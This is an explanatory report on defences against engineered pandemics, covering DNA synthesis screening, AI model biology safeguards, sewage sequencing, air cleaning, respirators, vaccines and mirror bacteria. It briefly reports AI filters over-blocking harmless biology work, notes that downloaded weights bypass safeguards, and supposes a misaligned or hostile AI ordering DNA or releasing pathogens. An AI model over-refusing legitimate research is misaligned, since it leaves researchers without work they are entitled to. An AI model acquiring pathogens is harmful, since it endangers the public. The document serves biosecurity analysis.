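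The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check customers, use screening software that the US standards institute NIST has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers, so the government no longer has to rely on their own assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

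The policy also covers new benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. They must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is a significant improvement, because checks on deliveries miss DNA that a laboratory makes for itself. But the machines that laboratories already own are exempt. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University criticises this exemption in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which adds that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but does not require it. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

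The rules don't cover private laboratories and companies that take no federal money, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its new work in time. A later administration could withdraw the policy.

Congress could close most of these gaps. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, whoever pays for the DNA. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA companies in an open letter asking for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies' support is unusual but makes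 sense, because a universal rule would stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks.

The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and member states must approve before it becomes law. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American laboratories. Suppliers with no American customers would not have that incentive.

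### Safeguards in AI models

AI developers can intervene earlier, by refusing to help someone plan an attack. But a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests blocked by Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, because the filters had stopped too much harmless work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to block work, such as virology and toxicology, that could serve either research or an attack.

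Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer more permissive models to organisations they have vetted. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's newest model still blocks most biology research tasks, but approved organisations can apply for the less restricted one. Infobae reports that OpenAI's model for vetted organisations, GPT-Rosalind-6, uses the same underlying model as the public GPT-6 Astra but refused 9% of questions in a hazardous-knowledge test, compared with 29% for Astra. DNA companies vet their customers in a similar way, and an attacker who works for an approved organisation could get past either check.

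Safeguards vary in quality across AI models. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of safe questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse over 90%. Safeguards also work only where developers maintain them. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, and the best downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones.

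Synthesis screening does not have this weakness, because it applies to the order no matter which AI, if any, helped design it. It would also apply to a misaligned AI that ordered DNA for its own purposes. But it protects against only some routes to a pathogen, whereas an AI model's safeguards can block help with all of them. Sentinel Bio is starting to work on other physical controls, including checks by automated laboratories and by companies that do experiments for customers. These checks would be particularly useful against a misaligned AI, which would need people or robots to do its laboratory work.

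### Limits on hazardous data

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about hazardous biology from the training data of several small language models. The models kept their other abilities and still did poorly on the hazardous subjects after further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. This is promising for downloadable models, since anyone with a copy can run it without an external filter. However, the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, so the method works best for information that is hard to find elsewhere.

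Some researchers therefore want to restrict the data itself. In early 2026, a group that included Jassi Pannu and Doni Bloomfield proposed in *Science* that governments sort new biological data into levels by how much it could help an AI design dangerous pathogens. Most data would stay open, and only vetted researchers could use the most hazardous data. Such limits would do little about data that is already public, since copies exist all over the world. They could do more to restrict access to the results of future experiments, if governments and funders agree on the levels before researchers publish those results.

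## Detecting an outbreak and blocking its spread

An attacker who gets past the controls on materials may release a pathogen no doctor has seen before. Vaccines and most laboratory tests are designed for particular pathogens, so developers can't start on them until someone has identified the new one. Other defences can work against a pathogen nobody has identified. A sequencing machine can read the genes of a virus nobody was looking for. An air filter traps small particles whatever they contain, and ultraviolet light damages molecules that all viruses need. Cleaning the air would do little against an agent that spreads through food or insects, but it suits airborne diseases, which are among the hardest to stop by other means.

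### From a sewage sample to an alarm

Many cities already test their sewage with PCR, which finds only the genetic sequences its users look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* describes CASPER, a network that collected 1,206 samples between December 2023 and December 2025 at 27 sites serving 13 million people.

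Staff at a treatment plant collect small amounts of sewage over a day and mix them. A laboratory concentrates the viruses, and a machine reads about a billion fragments of genetic material. Software flags fragments that match a dangerous pathogen or that join a known virus to genes it doesn't naturally have. It can also look for any sequence that grows more common each week, which is how an unfamiliar agent would show up. Reviewers check the flags, and the team warns the local health department.

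SecureBio Detection (2026), formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory, analyses samples for CASPER. It now gives flagged fragments to an AI model before human reviewers, which has cut the reviewers' work by about 80%. Its fastest warning so far, about measles in a sample from 9 March 2026, reached a local health partner on 16 March. The team thinks it could cut this delay from seven days to five, and eventually to three with much more money.

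CASPER first detected measles from a single case in an area of more than a million people, and by March it had detected measles 21 times. We can't tell from these detections how sensitive the system is, because nobody has counted the measles cases it missed.

### How many people catch the virus before the alarm

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, combined sewage data from four studies with estimates of how many people had each virus. Suppose a laboratory reads n fragments a week, and a share r of them come from the virus in a week when 1% of the population catches it. Each 1% of the population infected then adds n × r fragments. If the alarm needs T fragments in total, the percentage of people infected by then is

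T / (n × r)

For the Covid virus, r ranged from 3.8 in 10 billion to 2.4 in 10 million, depending on the study. If a billion fragments are sequenced each week and the alarm needs 100 viral fragments, the higher value of r means the alarm sounds when 0.42% of people have caught the virus, or 4,200 in a city of a million. At the lower value, the formula gives 263%, so the alarm never sounds. Grimm and colleagues attribute such differences partly to sewer systems and laboratory methods. Improving the method could therefore matter far more than doubling the amount of sequencing.

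A more ambitious target is to detect the virus by the time 0.01% of people have caught it. That would require sequencing about 42 billion fragments a week, even at the higher value of r. Laboratories can reduce the cost with molecular probes that pull out fragments of about 40 known respiratory viruses. In the two studies that used such probes, detecting a virus like Covid by the 0.01% mark became 24 to 29 times cheaper. But the probes may make the system worse at finding something unexpected, which is the main reason to use metagenomic sequencing.

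These figures leave out the time between taking a sample and giving the warning. If infections double every three days, a seven-day delay raises 0.42% to about 2%.

Sampling patients can detect an outbreak earlier, but it costs more. Siddhanth Sharma and colleagues (2022) modelled a network called Threat Net that would sequence samples from emergency patients at hospitals covering 30% of the US population. They estimated a 95% chance of detecting a virus like Covid by the time 79 people had caught it, for $400 million to $800 million a year. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm suggests that the United States invest up to $100 million in a system that combines metagenomic sequencing with AI analysis. All these sums are uncertain, and Brown University School of Public Health notes that few studies have rigorously examined the cost-effectiveness of wastewater monitoring.

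Nasal swabs contain much less irrelevant material than sewage, but each covers only one person. SecureBio Detection's field workers have collected over 16,000 swabs in Boston, three quarters of them in the latest respiratory season. At their recent pace of roughly 450 swabs a week, the chance that at least one of a week's swabs comes from an infected person is 36% when 0.1% of people have the virus and 99% when 1% do.

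Travellers are useful to sample because they can carry a new pathogen between continents. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already collects nasal swabs and wastewater from thousands of international travellers each week, according to IFP, a think tank. In early tests, human viruses made up a much larger share of the genetic material in aircraft wastewater than in city sewage.

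*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) modelled three ways to decide when to sequence samples from a deployed military population. Continuous environmental sampling detected a virus like the original Covid strain soonest, followed by wearable sensors that detect early signs of illness, and then by waiting for symptoms. Sampling and sensors lost much of their advantage over waiting when the disease spread very easily, developed quickly or gave most people symptoms, so environmental sampling is most valuable against diseases that develop slowly or infect many people without causing symptoms.

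### An agent that spreads silently

A pathogen that caused no symptoms for months could infect most of a city before anyone went to hospital. Threat Net would miss it, because it samples only people who seek emergency care. Sewage monitoring can still detect such a pathogen. In 2013, Israel's monitoring programme found poliovirus in sewage from the town of Rahat, and a mass vaccination campaign ended the outbreak before it paralysed any children.

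Israel had several advantages, though. It knew which virus to look for and had a vaccine, and poliovirus multiplies in the gut, so plenty of it reaches the sewers. Many respiratory viruses are harder to find in sewage. Grimm and colleagues found no influenza fragments in any of their four untargeted datasets, partly because influenza was rare during some of the sampling.

Buterin argues that widespread real-time sequencing would make a quietly spreading weapon very unlikely to reach the whole world unnoticed. That is plausible for viruses that reach sewage or the nose in large amounts. Detecting others would require more kinds of samples, so SecureBio Detection has begun to study blood donations.

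Early detection also helps only if someone acts on it. An outbreak that has reached 0.42% of people needs about seven more doublings to reach half of them, which takes three weeks if it doubles every three days. Officials would have to impose costly measures in that time, perhaps before anyone has fallen ill. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) recommends developing decision frameworks, response protocols and staff capacity at the same time as the detection technology, rather than afterward. Rules agreed in advance would be particularly useful against a silent agent, because the usual trigger for action, a rise in hospital admissions, would come too late.

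### How clean air lowers the dose

An infected person breathes out virus in tiny droplets, the smallest of which can float for hours. In a room where the air mixes well, the concentration settles at

C = E / Q

where E is the amount of virus the person breathes out per hour and Q is the volume of clean air the room receives per hour. Opening a window adds to Q, and so does a filter. Ultraviolet light adds to it in effect, by inactivating virus that is still in the air. Engineers divide Q by the volume of the room to get "equivalent air changes per hour".

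Four times as much clean air cuts the dose to a quarter, but the effect on infections depends on how contagious the disease is. A common model gives the chance of infection as 1 − e^(−d), where d is the dose. In this model, cutting the dose to a quarter reduces a 10% chance of infection to 2.6%, but a 95% chance only to 53%. Clean air also protects people less when they talk face to face, because the virus reaches the listener before it mixes with the rest of the air.

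Ordinary germicidal lamps can injure skin and eyes, so engineers aim them at the air near the ceiling or enclose them. Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, about 222 nanometres, which barely penetrates the dead outer layer of the skin. Far-UVC lamps can therefore shine into a room while people are using it.

Filters and lamps perform very well in laboratory tests. One manufacturer's filter removed over 99% of virus particles from a room-sized chamber in 20 minutes. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) continuously released bacteria into a similar chamber, and far-UVC lamps reduced the number in the air by 98.4%. That is equivalent to 184 air changes an hour, compared with the five that the CDC recommends.

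A study in a hospital ward also provides good evidence that ultraviolet light can reduce airborne infection. In Lima, Rod Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a ward with tuberculosis patients to guinea pigs. When conventional ultraviolet lamps near the ward's ceiling were on, 9.5% of the animals caught tuberculosis, compared with 35% when the lamps were off. The lamps may protect people less, because the guinea pigs breathed only air from the ward, while people also meet each other elsewhere.

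William Wells installed ultraviolet lamps in schools near Philadelphia, and during a measles epidemic in 1941, far fewer susceptible children caught the disease in classrooms with lamps than in those without. Later trials in rural New York and a London suburb found little benefit. Many of the New York children rode to school together on buses that had no lamps, where they could have infected one another.

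### Trials in care homes

Care homes are a good place to test air cleaning because residents rarely leave and infections often kill them. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, tested portable filters in England. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested conventional ultraviolet lamps in Australia. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, tested far-UVC in Denmark. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

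| Trial | What it tested | Infection ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | Filters in shared rooms and bedrooms; 91 homes, randomised | 0.92 (0.64 to 1.33) |
| Shoubridge and colleagues | Conventional ultraviolet in shared areas; four homes, randomised | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.09) |
| Kristensen and colleagues | Far-UVC in shared rooms; one home, not randomised | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.34) |
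| Kristensen and colleagues | Far-UVC in shared rooms and bedrooms; one home, not randomised | 0.69 (0.23 to 2.07) |

The English trial found no benefit, and its uncertainty range excludes a reduction in respiratory infections larger than 36%. Residents who had filters only in shared rooms took antibiotics on fewer days, but the researchers consider this a false positive because they made so many comparisons.

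Critics say the filters were too weak. In CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech calculate that the filters provided only one or two air changes an hour. The bedroom units supplied 60 cubic metres of clean air an hour, which is 1.5 changes in a room of 40 cubic metres. If the room already had a similar amount of fresh air, the filter would halve the dose at best, so the trial did not test the fourfold reduction that Buterin hopes for. But Hay and colleagues chose quiet settings because they thought residents would not accept more noise and cold air, and stronger filters would not help if residents turned them off.

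The critics also suspect that many filters were off. Marr bases this on a sentence in the paper about low adherence, but that sentence is in a list of possible explanations, and according to the next sentence, staff reported that the filters were usually on. The median filter was in use on 97% of days. This record is not conclusive either, because no researcher visited to check, and a filter might have run for only part of a day.

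In the Australian trial, the planned analysis found no clear effect. A second analysis found 12.2% fewer infections, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers added it after extending the trial. The lamps were only in shared areas, so they could not prevent infections in bedrooms.

The lamps are probably not the main cause of the spectacular Danish result for shared rooms. The home with less far-UVC did better than the home with more, and it cleaned its shared rooms daily, while the other cleaned them weekly. The count also included urinary infections, which often come from a patient's own bacteria and which no lamp could prevent. At least one author is affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer. Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge that bias is likely and call for a randomised trial.

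Evidence from other buildings is also mixed. *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* cites a randomised trial in 95 Italian classrooms, where air purifiers reduced pollution by 28% and absences by 11%. Some of those absences may have been unrelated to infections. The research centre PreMiEr (2026) reviewed far-UVC in hospitals and found that it can reduce germs in the air and on surfaces, but that most studies were short and took place under controlled conditions.

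### Whether far-UVC is safe

Studies so far suggest that far-UVC doesn't harm skin or eyes within the legal exposure limits. The Danish trial kept exposure within a daily limit of 23 millijoules per square centimetre by switching the lamps on and off and pointing them away from beds. But the researchers discarded their questionnaire about harms because the answers were poor quality, so the trial provides little evidence about side effects. Nobody has followed large numbers of people through decades of daily exposure.

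Ozone is a more immediate concern. Far-UVC turns some of the oxygen in air into ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with other chemicals to form fine particles. Zhe Peng and colleagues (2023) tested eight lamps from five manufacturers and found about ten times as much ozone as earlier reports had suggested. Preliminary ozone measurements in the Danish homes were below the instrument's detection limit, and the researchers plan to publish fuller results. Fresh air removes ozone, so designers should combine far-UVC with ventilation instead of using it to reduce ventilation.

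### Respirators for essential workers

Masks can protect people in places where nobody has treated the air. A reusable respirator has a rubber facepiece and replaceable filters. The best common type, P100, stops at least 99.97% of test particles, while a disposable N95 mask stops at least 95%. Air that leaks in around the edge bypasses the filter entirely:

share inhaled = leak + (1 − leak) × share that passes the filter

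If 1% of the air a person inhales leaks in around the filter, someone wearing a P100 respirator inhales about 1% of the particles and someone wearing an N95 about 6%. With a 10% leak, the figures are 10% and 14.5%, so the better filter makes little difference. US workplace rules assume that a properly fitted respirator of either type cuts exposure tenfold. Many reusable models let unfiltered breath out through a valve, so they protect the wearer better than they protect people nearby.

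The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, counted about 55 million workers in essential industries in 2020. Giving each of them a reusable respirator and spare filters, at $40 a set, would cost about $2.2 billion, or $220 million a year if the stock lasted ten years. Giving each a $1 disposable mask every day for six months would cost about $10 billion. These rough figures leave out storage, fit testing and training, but they show why reusable respirators suit a stockpile. Respirators would also be useful early in an outbreak, when power stations and hospitals need staff and there is no vaccine yet.

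Masks have protected people less in trials than their filters would suggest, largely because of how people use them. Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2022) promoted masks in Bangladeshi villages, where the share of people wearing them properly rose from 13% to 42%. Villages that received surgical masks had 11% fewer confirmed infections with symptoms. Mark Loeb and colleagues (2022) compared N95s with surgical masks among about 1,000 health workers and could not show that N95s were better. Those workers could also catch Covid at home, where they did not wear masks.

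### Testing Buterin's estimate

Buterin estimates that combining several defences could stop any existing airborne disease, including measles. Better air quality would reduce transmission fourfold, immediate tests that lead infected people to quarantine would reduce it threefold, and a general boost to the immune system in the airways would reduce it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold. If each person with a measles-like disease would otherwise infect 15 others, they would instead infect an average of 15/18, or 0.83, and the outbreak would shrink. The margin is thin, because common estimates for measles range from 12 to 18, and at 18 each person would still infect one other on average, so the outbreak would not shrink.

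The calculation assumes that all transmission happens where the air is cleaned. Suppose only 60% does. The other 40% continues as before, and cleaning the air leaves a quarter of the 60%, so total transmission falls to 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55 of its former level. This is a reduction by a factor of 1.8 instead of 4, and R for the measles-like disease is also 1.8. Perfectly clean air in the same places would lower R only to 1.3. With a fourfold reduction where the air is cleaned, at least 93% of transmission would have to happen in those places for R to fall below 1.

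The table applies the same calculation to a disease with an R of 3, like early Covid. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Measles-like disease | Covid-like disease |
|---|---|---|
| All of Buterin's factors apply everywhere | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Only 60% of transmission happens in treated air | 1.8 | 0.37 |
| Quarantine reduces transmission by 1.5, not 3 | 3.7 | 0.73 |
| The immune boost does not exist | 5.5 | 1.1 |

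The third row reflects how people behaved during the pandemic. In British surveys by Louise Smith and colleagues (2021), only about 43% of people with Covid symptoms said they had fully isolated. If 43% of people isolate and isolation prevents 80% of the infections each would cause, transmission falls by a factor of about 1.5. Better support, such as sick pay, could raise the share who isolate. Buterin's version also needs a device that detects an infection within hours, before the person feels ill, and nobody sells one.

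People with symptoms can now be tested faster. CIDRAP's *Point-of-care respiratory virus testing in nursing homes could prevent hospital transfers* describes a randomised trial of on-site PCR testing in 20 Toronto homes. CTV News reports that the machines give results in about 35 minutes, while laboratories in the province take three to seven days on average. Testing may prevent hospital transfers by allowing earlier treatment, so that benefit doesn't tell us how much testing reduces spread.

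Multiplying the factors also assumes that the defences work independently. Quarantine keeps infected people out of offices and schools, where the air may be clean, and leaves them at home, where it probably isn't. Suppose each infected person lives with two others and, without defences, would infect both of them plus 13 people elsewhere. If the defences cut transmission by the full factor of 18 outside the home but not at all inside it, each person infects 0.72 people elsewhere. But all three members of the household catch the disease, so together they spread it to about 2.2 other households, and the outbreak grows.

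Homes therefore need protection too, and masks could help outside them. If 60% of people wore respirators that let in a tenth of the virus wherever they might be exposed, transmission would fall to 46% of its former level. That would lower R from 1.8 to 0.84. Few people would wear a respirator at dinner with their family, though, so the real reduction would be smaller.

Buterin offers his figures as rough illustrations and thinks much larger reductions are possible. He says a war fought with AI-designed pathogens would remain extremely dangerous whatever people do. His estimate is too optimistic for a new disease as contagious as measles, but defences much weaker than he estimates could still end an outbreak of one that spreads like early Covid.

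### What trials could settle

Sequencing has found known viruses such as measles in routine use, but the evidence that it can catch a new pathogen early comes from models. To measure how many outbreaks it misses, researchers could compare its measles detections with the cases doctors report in the same areas. They could also run drills in which someone adds a harmless, made-up genetic sequence to the sewage without telling the analysts when. Demarsh and colleagues recommend a limited deployment, which could include such tests.

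Respirators and filters have been shown to remove particles in everyday use, but no one has proved that cleaning the air in many ordinary buildings greatly reduces infections among their occupants. *ClinicalTrials.Veeva's Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* lists as completed a Canadian trial that compared far-UVC with placebo lamps in care homes. The trial's results should be much more informative than Denmark's. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of ultraviolet devices in French nursing homes.

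A decisive trial would set a target for clean air, such as a fourfold increase, and use sensors to check that every room reached it. It would treat nearly all the places where participants spend time, including bedrooms, so boarding schools and military barracks would be good sites. The control group should have convincing dummies, such as those in *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, which were real purifiers with the filters removed and a sound generator added. Regular swabs would catch infections without symptoms, and sequencing the viruses would help show whether participants caught them from each other or from outside the site.

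Such a trial need not be enormous. A trial as precise as Hay and colleagues' would have about a 90% chance of detecting a 45% reduction in infections, which is the reduction the calculation implies if 60% of transmission happens in treated air. Reliably detecting a 25% reduction would take roughly 300 care homes instead of 91.

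## Vaccines, treatments and organisms that escape immunity

Clean air, masks and quarantine can slow an outbreak while scientists prepare a vaccine. How long these measures must last depends on the time taken by every step from reading the agent's genome to protecting most of the population. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others.

### From a genome to a protected population

Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna's vaccine uses mRNA, genetic instructions that the body's cells briefly follow to make one of the virus's proteins. The immune system then learns to recognise that protein. The table shows how long the vaccine took to reach authorisation in the United States.

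| Step | Days | What AI could save |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | Little for a familiar kind of virus, perhaps a lot for an unfamiliar one |
| First batch and preparation for trials | 63 | Some planning and paperwork |
| Early trials of safety and dose | 133 | Fewer poor candidates, but not the weeks of watching volunteers |
| Large trial, up to its first result | 112 | Faster recruitment and analysis, but not the wait for infections |
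| Application and review | 32 | Much of the reading and checking |

The design took only two days because researchers had spent years studying the same protein in related viruses. Human trials took 245 of the 342 days. In the large trial, about 30,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers then had to wait for enough of them to catch Covid. The first result came from 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. AI cannot make volunteers catch a disease sooner, and measures that slow the outbreak lengthen the wait.

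Making and delivering the vaccines took even longer. By the end of 2021, about 58% of the world's people had received at least one dose, but fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries had. The Hoover Institution points out that parents also have to believe a vaccine is safe and worthwhile before they will give it to a child. In 2009, the United States rushed to make a swine flu vaccine, but most of the doses arrived after the autumn wave had peaked, and the virus infected about 60 million Americans.

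### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021, the G7 countries backed a plan to have three things ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat: an accurate rapid test, a first set of treatments, and a vaccine with emergency authorisation that factories can begin to make at scale. *100 Days Mission*, from the vaccine-funding coalition CEPI, estimates that a Covid vaccine on that schedule could have prevented nearly 800 million infections by the end of 2021 in lower-middle-income countries alone.

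To meet the target, developers would have to do most of the testing before an outbreak. They could take a prototype vaccine for each family of viruses through early trials and learn which immune response predicts protection. When a new member of the family appeared, they would adapt the prototype to it, and regulators might authorise the adapted vaccine after a small trial that measured this response. The method works less well for an agent unlike those in any known family.

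Rwanda came close to this in 2024. It declared an outbreak of Marburg virus on 27 September and began vaccinating health workers nine days later, using an experimental vaccine that had already been through early trials. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (2025), which tracks the mission, considers this proof that the goal is achievable. Rwanda's response is good evidence that a country can deploy an existing candidate quickly, but the outbreak ended after 66 cases, too soon to show how well the vaccine worked.

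Few candidates are that far along. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the 100-day target cannot yet be met in many areas. In the year it covers, only three vaccine candidates for the priority diseases advanced to the next stage of human trials.

### How much earlier measures have to slow the disease

If cases double every four days, one case becomes 2^25, or about 34 million, in 100 days. If they double every 20 days, one case becomes 32 in the same time. A vaccine that arrives on day 100 is therefore of little use unless something else has slowed the disease.

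Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 68 million have caught the disease when work on a vaccine begins. Authorisation takes 100 days, and reaching most people takes another 100. Total infections will stay below 1% of the population only if they grow less than 680-fold in those 200 days. That is 9.4 doublings, so each has to take at least 21 days. If each infection leads to the next after about five days, lengthening the doubling time from four days to 21 means reducing R from about 2.4 to about 1.18, so the earlier measures have to halve transmission.

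A small shortfall would greatly increase infections. If the earlier dose-reduction estimate is right, cleaning the air in places that account for 60% of transmission would cut total transmission by 45%. R would then be 1.31, and the same calculation gives 48 million infections by day 200 instead of 680,000. The true number would be lower because fewer people would be left to infect, but the vaccine would still come too late for much of the country. Finishing the vaccine 50 days sooner would reduce the calculated total about 15-fold, so faster vaccines and slower spread can partly substitute for each other.

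### What AI has designed so far

A designed molecule has to attach to its target in a laboratory, then protect animals, and then work in people. Most would-be medicines fail at one of these steps.

AI has advanced fastest at the first stage. In 2025, the company Chai Discovery tested up to 20 AI-designed antibodies against each of 52 targets, and for half of the targets, at least one antibody attached. Older methods often search through millions of candidates. Kyle Swanson and colleagues (2025) had a team of AI agents redesign antibody fragments for newer variants of the Covid virus, and two of the 92 designs looked promising in binding tests. An antibody that attaches to a virus does not always stop it from infecting cells.

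Some designs have also worked in animals. Susana Vázquez Torres and colleagues (2025) used AI to design proteins that saved mice from lethal doses of snake toxins. Aarti Krishnan and colleagues (2025) made 24 antibiotic candidates from AI designs. Seven killed bacteria selectively. In mice, one reduced gonorrhoea infections and another reduced infections with the drug-resistant skin bacterium MRSA.

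The Secretariat's 2026 report highlights VaxSeer, an AI system from MIT that predicts which flu strains a vaccine should target. On past data for one type of flu, its choices scored better than the World Health Organization's in nine of ten seasons, but nobody received a vaccine based on them. South Korea approved a computer-designed Covid vaccine, SKYCovione, in 2022 after a trial of about 4,000 adults. Its designers mostly used methods older than today's AI.

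Human trials of AI-designed medicines have mostly been for chronic diseases. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, improved lung capacity in a 71-patient trial published in 2025. Among antivirals, the closest equivalent with a large success is ensitrelvir, though it began with a conventional computer search of known compounds. In a 2025 trial of people living with a Covid patient, 2.9% of those who took it fell ill, compared with 9.0% of those on placebo.

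In an emergency, AI may help most by finding new uses for existing drugs, because doctors already know how safe they are. In February 2020, weeks after the first reports of Covid, BenevolentAI used its software to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment, but American regulators did not authorise it for Covid until November. A British trial of about 8,000 hospital patients later found that 12% of those who received the drug died, compared with 14% of the others.

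### Treatments that do not require knowledge of the agent

A broad-spectrum drug works against many agents, so doctors could try it before anyone has developed a specific one. Remdesivir blocks copying machinery that many viruses share. Given early to high-risk Covid patients, it cut hospital admissions from 5.3% to 0.7%. But in an Ebola trial, 53% of patients on remdesivir died, compared with about 34% of those given either of two Ebola-specific antibody treatments. Such drugs are worth stockpiling, but nobody can know in advance which new viruses they will work against.

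Other treatments act on the patient's body instead of the virus. The cheap steroid dexamethasone calms an immune system that is damaging the lungs. It reduced deaths among Covid patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%. The result was announced 89 days after the trial's first patient enrolled. Treatment trials in hospitals can be this quick because the participants are already ill.

Doctors can also stimulate the immune system. In a trial published in 2023, one injection of interferon lambda, a protein that triggers cells' defenses against viruses, roughly halved hospital visits among Covid patients. But the tuberculosis vaccine BCG, which some researchers hoped would strengthen general immunity, did not protect health workers from Covid in a trial of nearly 4,000.

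Newer methods have worked in animals. In 2025, Dusan Bogunovic's team at Columbia University protected hamsters from the Covid virus with mRNA encoding ten antiviral proteins, though the effect lasts only days. In 2026, Bali Pulendran's team at Stanford reported that a nasal vaccine protected mice for about three months against several unrelated viruses and bacteria. These results make the immune boost Buterin hopes for more plausible, but they are not enough to count on it working in people.

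### Several agents at once, and agents that evade immunity

In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Buterin set out to rebut, a hostile AI releases a dozen biological agents in major cities. Planning for 12 simultaneous outbreaks is harder than planning for 12 separate ones, because the same laboratories, factories and trial sites would have to handle them all. Even if each vaccine had a 90% chance of being ready in time, the chance that all 12 would be is only 28%. Planners would have to decide which agent to tackle first, probably with poor early data on how fast each was spreading.

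The need to defend against several agents therefore strengthens the case for defences that work against all of them, such as respirators, and for factories that can switch between vaccines, as mRNA factories can. Buterin expects an automatic system to eventually turn a newly discovered pathogen's genome into instructions for adjusting people's immune systems. That would remove much of the design and manufacturing delay, but people would still need evidence that the adjustment was safe.

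An agent could also evade the immunity that people already have, making a stockpiled vaccine useless. Omicron, a natural variant of the Covid virus, is a mild example. When scientists reported it in November 2021, vaccine makers already had a working product, running factories and plenty of willing volunteers, but Britain did not authorise the first updated vaccine until August 2022. Older vaccines still prevented many severe cases, though an attacker's agent might leave less of that protection. Planners should therefore spend part of their budget on production capacity and protective equipment, not only on finished vaccines.

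Buterin says his arguments about biological attacks do not cover mirror life, but he thinks it is easier to see how people could defend against it. Most specialists who have studied the question disagree.

### Why mirror bacteria might escape natural defences

Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Evolution could not turn an ordinary bacterium into one, because all these molecules would have to change at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

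The main warning came from Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Some of the 38 scientists who wrote it had previously hoped to create mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues explain that immune cells recognise bacteria through molecules that fit together like a hand and a glove, and mirror molecules would mostly not fit. The body also has to cut up an invader's proteins before it can start producing many kinds of antibody, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting.

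Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system usually clears them. Mirror bacteria that entered the same way might keep multiplying. They would probably lack working toxins, but large enough numbers could kill the host anyway. *Microbial Primer* (Cooper and Sweere, 2026) gives inherited disorders that disable one part of the immune system as the closest comparison. Some of these disorders kill 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria might evade several parts of the immune system at once.

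The same mismatch would protect mirror bacteria outdoors. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in them, and microbes that eat bacteria would struggle to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have less food, since they could not use most natural sugars, but they could use some nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. Even if they grew slowly, they could still spread if very little killed them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

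### What scientists agree on and dispute

Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was at least a decade away. In Think Global Health, two of them put it at 10 to 30 years. Nobody has assembled even an ordinary living cell entirely from non-living parts. Estimates based on the past pace of research may be too long if AI speeds up the chemistry. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, George Church, one of the group's 38 members, told Harvard Magazine that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work.

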